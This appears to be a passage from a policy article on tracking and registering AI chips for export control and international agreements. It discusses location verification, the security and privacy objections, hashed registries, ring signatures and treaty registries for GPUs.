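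Nvidia has argued that chip diversion is too small a problem to justify such measures. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, Infobae reports. But Epoch AI's tally of publicly alleged diversion comes to about a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total capacity. Even if half the allegations were false, the remaining diversion would be substantial.

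Nvidia's Jensen Huang has since stopped calling chip smuggling "fake news" and softened his opposition to laws against diversion, according to the House China committee chairman's account in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*.

### A new target for attackers

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposed an early version of the bill, fears that a flaw in the tracking mechanism would affect lawful users everywhere. An attacker might use it to locate the chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, or to disrupt those systems. Old chips would keep the flaw if their owners didn't install a fix. The group also pointed out that the Senate version required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could lead to a kill switch.

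Both the group and Nvidia cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. It let the government decode users' communications. The next year an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the access system, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that Clipper gave access to the content of messages, whereas location software would see neither the models on a GPU nor their data, and that a software update would be enough, without new hardware. These are important differences, but software that thousands of data centres have to run is an attractive target too. The risk depends on the type of software. A program that only passes a challenge to the GPU needs few privileges. A more accurate check would use custom firmware to answer before signing, and a flaw in firmware could do far more damage.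 Commerce may therefore have to accept less precise locations in return for safer software.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also worries that the mechanism would slow the chips down. An occasional check would slow them very little. A GPU that stopped work for a full second every day to answer one would lose about 0.001 percent of its computing time.

### What the records would reveal

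A registry entry contains information that a data centre's operator may want to hide. If a competitor learned that a company had registered 10,000 new GPUs at a site in Johor, it could estimate how large a model the company was about to train. A foreign military could use the same records as a list of targets.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that operators already collect more revealing data than a location check would. A GPU's power use can show when a company is training a model, while a location check would place the GPU only to within about 50 miles. The companies would keep the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

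Location checks in Alpay and Alpay's tests were accurate to about fifty miles at best, and many checks would reveal less. But the registry would also record the declared address, so imprecise checks would offer little privacy if someone stole the records. Keeping the data at Nvidia wouldn't reassure cloud companies that compete with it, and American authorities can order Nvidia, as an American company, to hand over its records.

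Foreign governments may object even if no data leaks. TechNet, an American technology trade group, warns that these governments could see remote checks as giving the United States a continuing view of systems inside their borders. They might respond by requiring locally controlled hardware.

### Competitors that advertise no tracking

Buyers could also choose other chips. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, predicts in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". He calls allies' concerns about American technology unfounded but expects a government mandate to make them worse. He is particularly worried that the bill raises the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is computing. He would give BIS more money and staff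 rather than impose a mandate.

Satellites offer a precedent. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign makers began selling satellites without American parts. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the change, writes in Townhall that Congress took almost 15 years to reform those rules. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

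The precedent shows that buyers will design their products without American parts if the rules are burdensome enough. Huawei's sales are weaker evidence, because they were in China, where the United States already restricted Nvidia's best chips for reasons unrelated to tracking. To replace American chips, a data centre in Malaysia would need a Chinese supplier with enough fast chips to spare, and Tang and Tran's production figures suggest that few would be available.

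Supporters expect tracking to help sales. NBC News reported that six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology told congressional leaders in June 2026 that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive. These companies might win business from the bill, so their endorsement isn't independent evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues more persuasively that, without tracking, the United States may block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common.

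BIS could give buyers a reason to prefer tracked chips by making them easier to license. For example, it could offer Malaysian companies whose GPUs pass regular checks an exemption like the one for American-headquartered companies there. Without such an offer, tracking gives honest buyers extra work and little in return.

### Open software and country-level answers

A registry can reveal less about its buyers, but each kind of secrecy makes tracing harder. The simplest measure is to publish the location software's code and let the buyer run it. The buyer's engineers can then read the code, build the program themselves and block every connection it doesn't need. BIS loses little by this, since the buyer could interrupt the check anyway and can't forge the GPU's signature. But the buyer would still have to trust the GPU's firmware, and CENSUS found that outsiders couldn't verify parts of it.

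The system could also report only the country. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to know "what country it goes to", Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The landmarks would still measure the delays, so an auditor both sides trusted could run them and send BIS a signed "in Malaysia" or "not shown to be in Malaysia". A smuggler could then move GPUs from Johor to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur without BIS noticing, and an inspector wouldn't know which city to visit.

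### Hashed entries

A registry operator can publish a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself. The hash commits the owner to a statement that an inspector can check later.

In a toy version, each data centre has a number and a GPU is at site 27. The owner chooses a secret random number, 64, and multiplies it by 27 to get 1,728. Dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 11, which the keeper publishes. A competitor who sees 11 can't tell which site it stands for, because any site number from 1 to 100 gives 11 with the right secret. When an inspector arrives, the owner reveals 27 and 64, and the inspector repeats the calculation to check that it gives 11.

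With numbers this small the owner could cheat, since site 28 with the secret 4 also gives 11. A real hash function prevents this in practice, but the secret is still necessary. Without it, a competitor could hash every plausible combination of owner, site and model until one matched. For 1,000 owners, 10,000 sites and ten models, there are 100 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can hash within minutes.

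A published list still reveals the number of entries. To hide the exact number, the keeper can hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. For about a million entries, this takes 20 rounds. The keeper publishes only the final hash. To prove that a GPU is in the registry, the owner shows the inspector the GPU's entry, the secret and 20 other hashes. The inspector can use these to recompute the final hash.

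This protects buyers well but makes the registry hard to search. If BIS found an H200 in Shenzhen, it couldn't look up the owner, because it wouldn't know the secret. It also couldn't see that fifty companies shared an address. A workable compromise would leave the hash of each GPU's public key readable and hide only the owner and site. The keeper would hold the secrets and open individual entries for investigators. Buyers would then have to trust the keeper, who might be an auditor in their own country. As with a blockchain, a front company could still commit to a false entry.

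### Proof that a chip belongs to a group

A chip can also prove that it is on an approved list without showing which chip it is. Suppose the list has two chips. Chip A has the public key (33, 3) and the private key 7, and chip B has the public key (51, 3) and the private key 11. The verifier sends the number 10 and asks for two numbers in return. It will cube the first and divide by 33, then cube the second and divide by 51. The two remainders must add up to 10.

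Chip A picks the second number freely, say 2. Its cube is 8, so the first number has to give a remainder of 2. Chip A uses its private key to calculate the first number: 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 29 when divided by 33. It sends back 29 and 2, and the verifier gets 2 + 8 = 10. Chip B could have sent the same pair by picking 29 freely and using its own private key to calculate 2. The verifier therefore knows that one of the two chips answered, but not which.

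Cryptographers call this a ring signature. Real versions use huge numbers and combine them in a safer way. Related methods, called group signatures, keep the answer short even when the group has millions of members. The trusted platform modules in many computers have long supported a method of this kind called direct anonymous attestation. Nvidia's current attestation token includes each GPU's identifier, so Nvidia would probably need new firmware and credentials to offer anonymous attestation.

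If the proofs were completely anonymous, one GPU left in Johor could produce them for 2,400 GPUs. To prevent this, each GPU can add a tag to its proofs that stays the same for a month and then changes. BIS could count the different tags each month, but it couldn't follow a particular GPU from one month to the next.

Suppose a front company registers 2,400 GPUs in Johor, moves 600 of them to Kuala Lumpur and then ships those 600 to China. The table shows what BIS would learn under each design.

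| Design | After the move to Kuala Lumpur | After the 600 GPUs fall silent | If one turns up in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full entries, open software | the move, if the location check is precise enough | which 600 are silent and who owns them | its last recorded owner |
| Country-level answers | nothing | which 600 are silent and who owns them | its last recorded owner |
| Hidden owner and site | nothing, unless the keeper reports it | which 600 are silent, but not whose they are | its owner, once the keeper opens the entry |
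| Group proof with monthly tags | nothing | that 600 fewer GPUs answered | only that it is genuine |

For export control, country-level answers are probably the best compromise, because they hide most of what a buyer wants to protect while still letting BIS trace a GPU to its last recorded owner. Group proofs give up too much traceability for export control, but they would suit an agreement between governments that want to know how many chips the other side has and don't need to know who owns each one.

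### Registries shared between states

Most proposals for an international registry aim to limit dangerous AI training rather than stop smuggling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)* suggests having chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. It argues that such a registry would be hard to evade, because anyone who wanted unrecorded "ghost chips" would have to build a factory to make them.

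In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states with certified rules for advanced AI could import the best chips. The agreement would begin with unique IDs and a registry, then add random audits and, later, on-chip security features. Access to chips is the reward for joining, so the plan works best with countries that can't make their own.

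*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global compute supply registry as part of a "pause button" for very large training runs. The registry would help show whether any organisation had gathered more computing power than an agreement allowed, and auditors would check the supply chain. This goes far beyond export control, because the registry would also have to include chips made and used in China.

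*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates the feasibility of a chip ownership and location registry as "High" and estimates that it would take less than a year to design and implement. Owners would register their chips and sites with a central regulator and report every sale. The rating means that the registry faces no major technical hurdle, not that governments are likely to agree to one. It assumes worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates.

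Buyers and rival governments would rely heavily on people to check the registry. International inspectors would visit declared data centres, look for a random sample of the chips and perhaps install their own cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Some nuclear treaties have allowed similar monitoring. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate them, but millions of chips were already in use in 2024 without any central record.

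*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* proposes using sales records to find chips that a government hasn't declared, on the grounds that even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. The argument is good when applied to Nvidia's chips but weaker for chips that a state makes in its own factories.

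### Keys from a rival's company

BIS can accept Nvidia's signature as evidence because the suspect is usually a smuggler. Under a treaty, the signature would be used to check whether governments are cheating, and Nvidia has to obey one of the governments involved.

If the United States and China agreed to limit their stocks of AI chips and used makers' keys to count them, Washington could order Nvidia to leave 50,000 GPUs out of the registry. It could also have Nvidia revoke the certificates of GPUs in China, making lawful chips there look fake. A Chinese inspector checking the signatures would find nothing wrong with the GPUs Washington chose to show. American inspectors would have the same problem with keys issued by Huawei.

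Requiring two signatures would solve part of this problem. Inspectors from both countries could watch a chip create its key after packaging, and each side would sign the registry entry. Neither country could then add an invented chip or remove a real one on its own. The countries would still need to count the dies leaving each factory, because a chip that nobody brought to the inspectors would be missing from the registry.

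The chip itself might also contain a backdoor that gives its maker's government the private key. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides examine each other's designs and test finished chips. This would be slow, since an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a hidden circuit might use very few of them. Scher and Thiergart think current chips are probably not secure enough against a determined state, and that better ones would take at least two more years.

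A separate security processor could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. It could be much simpler than a GPU, so both governments would have a better chance of checking the whole design. A tamper-proof enclosure around the processor and the GPU would stop anyone from separating them. Both sides would still have to watch the processors being made and fitted, or one of them could substitute a version with a backdoor. Until such hardware exists, rival governments would have to rely mainly on inspectors and cameras, and could use signatures to choose which machines to examine first.
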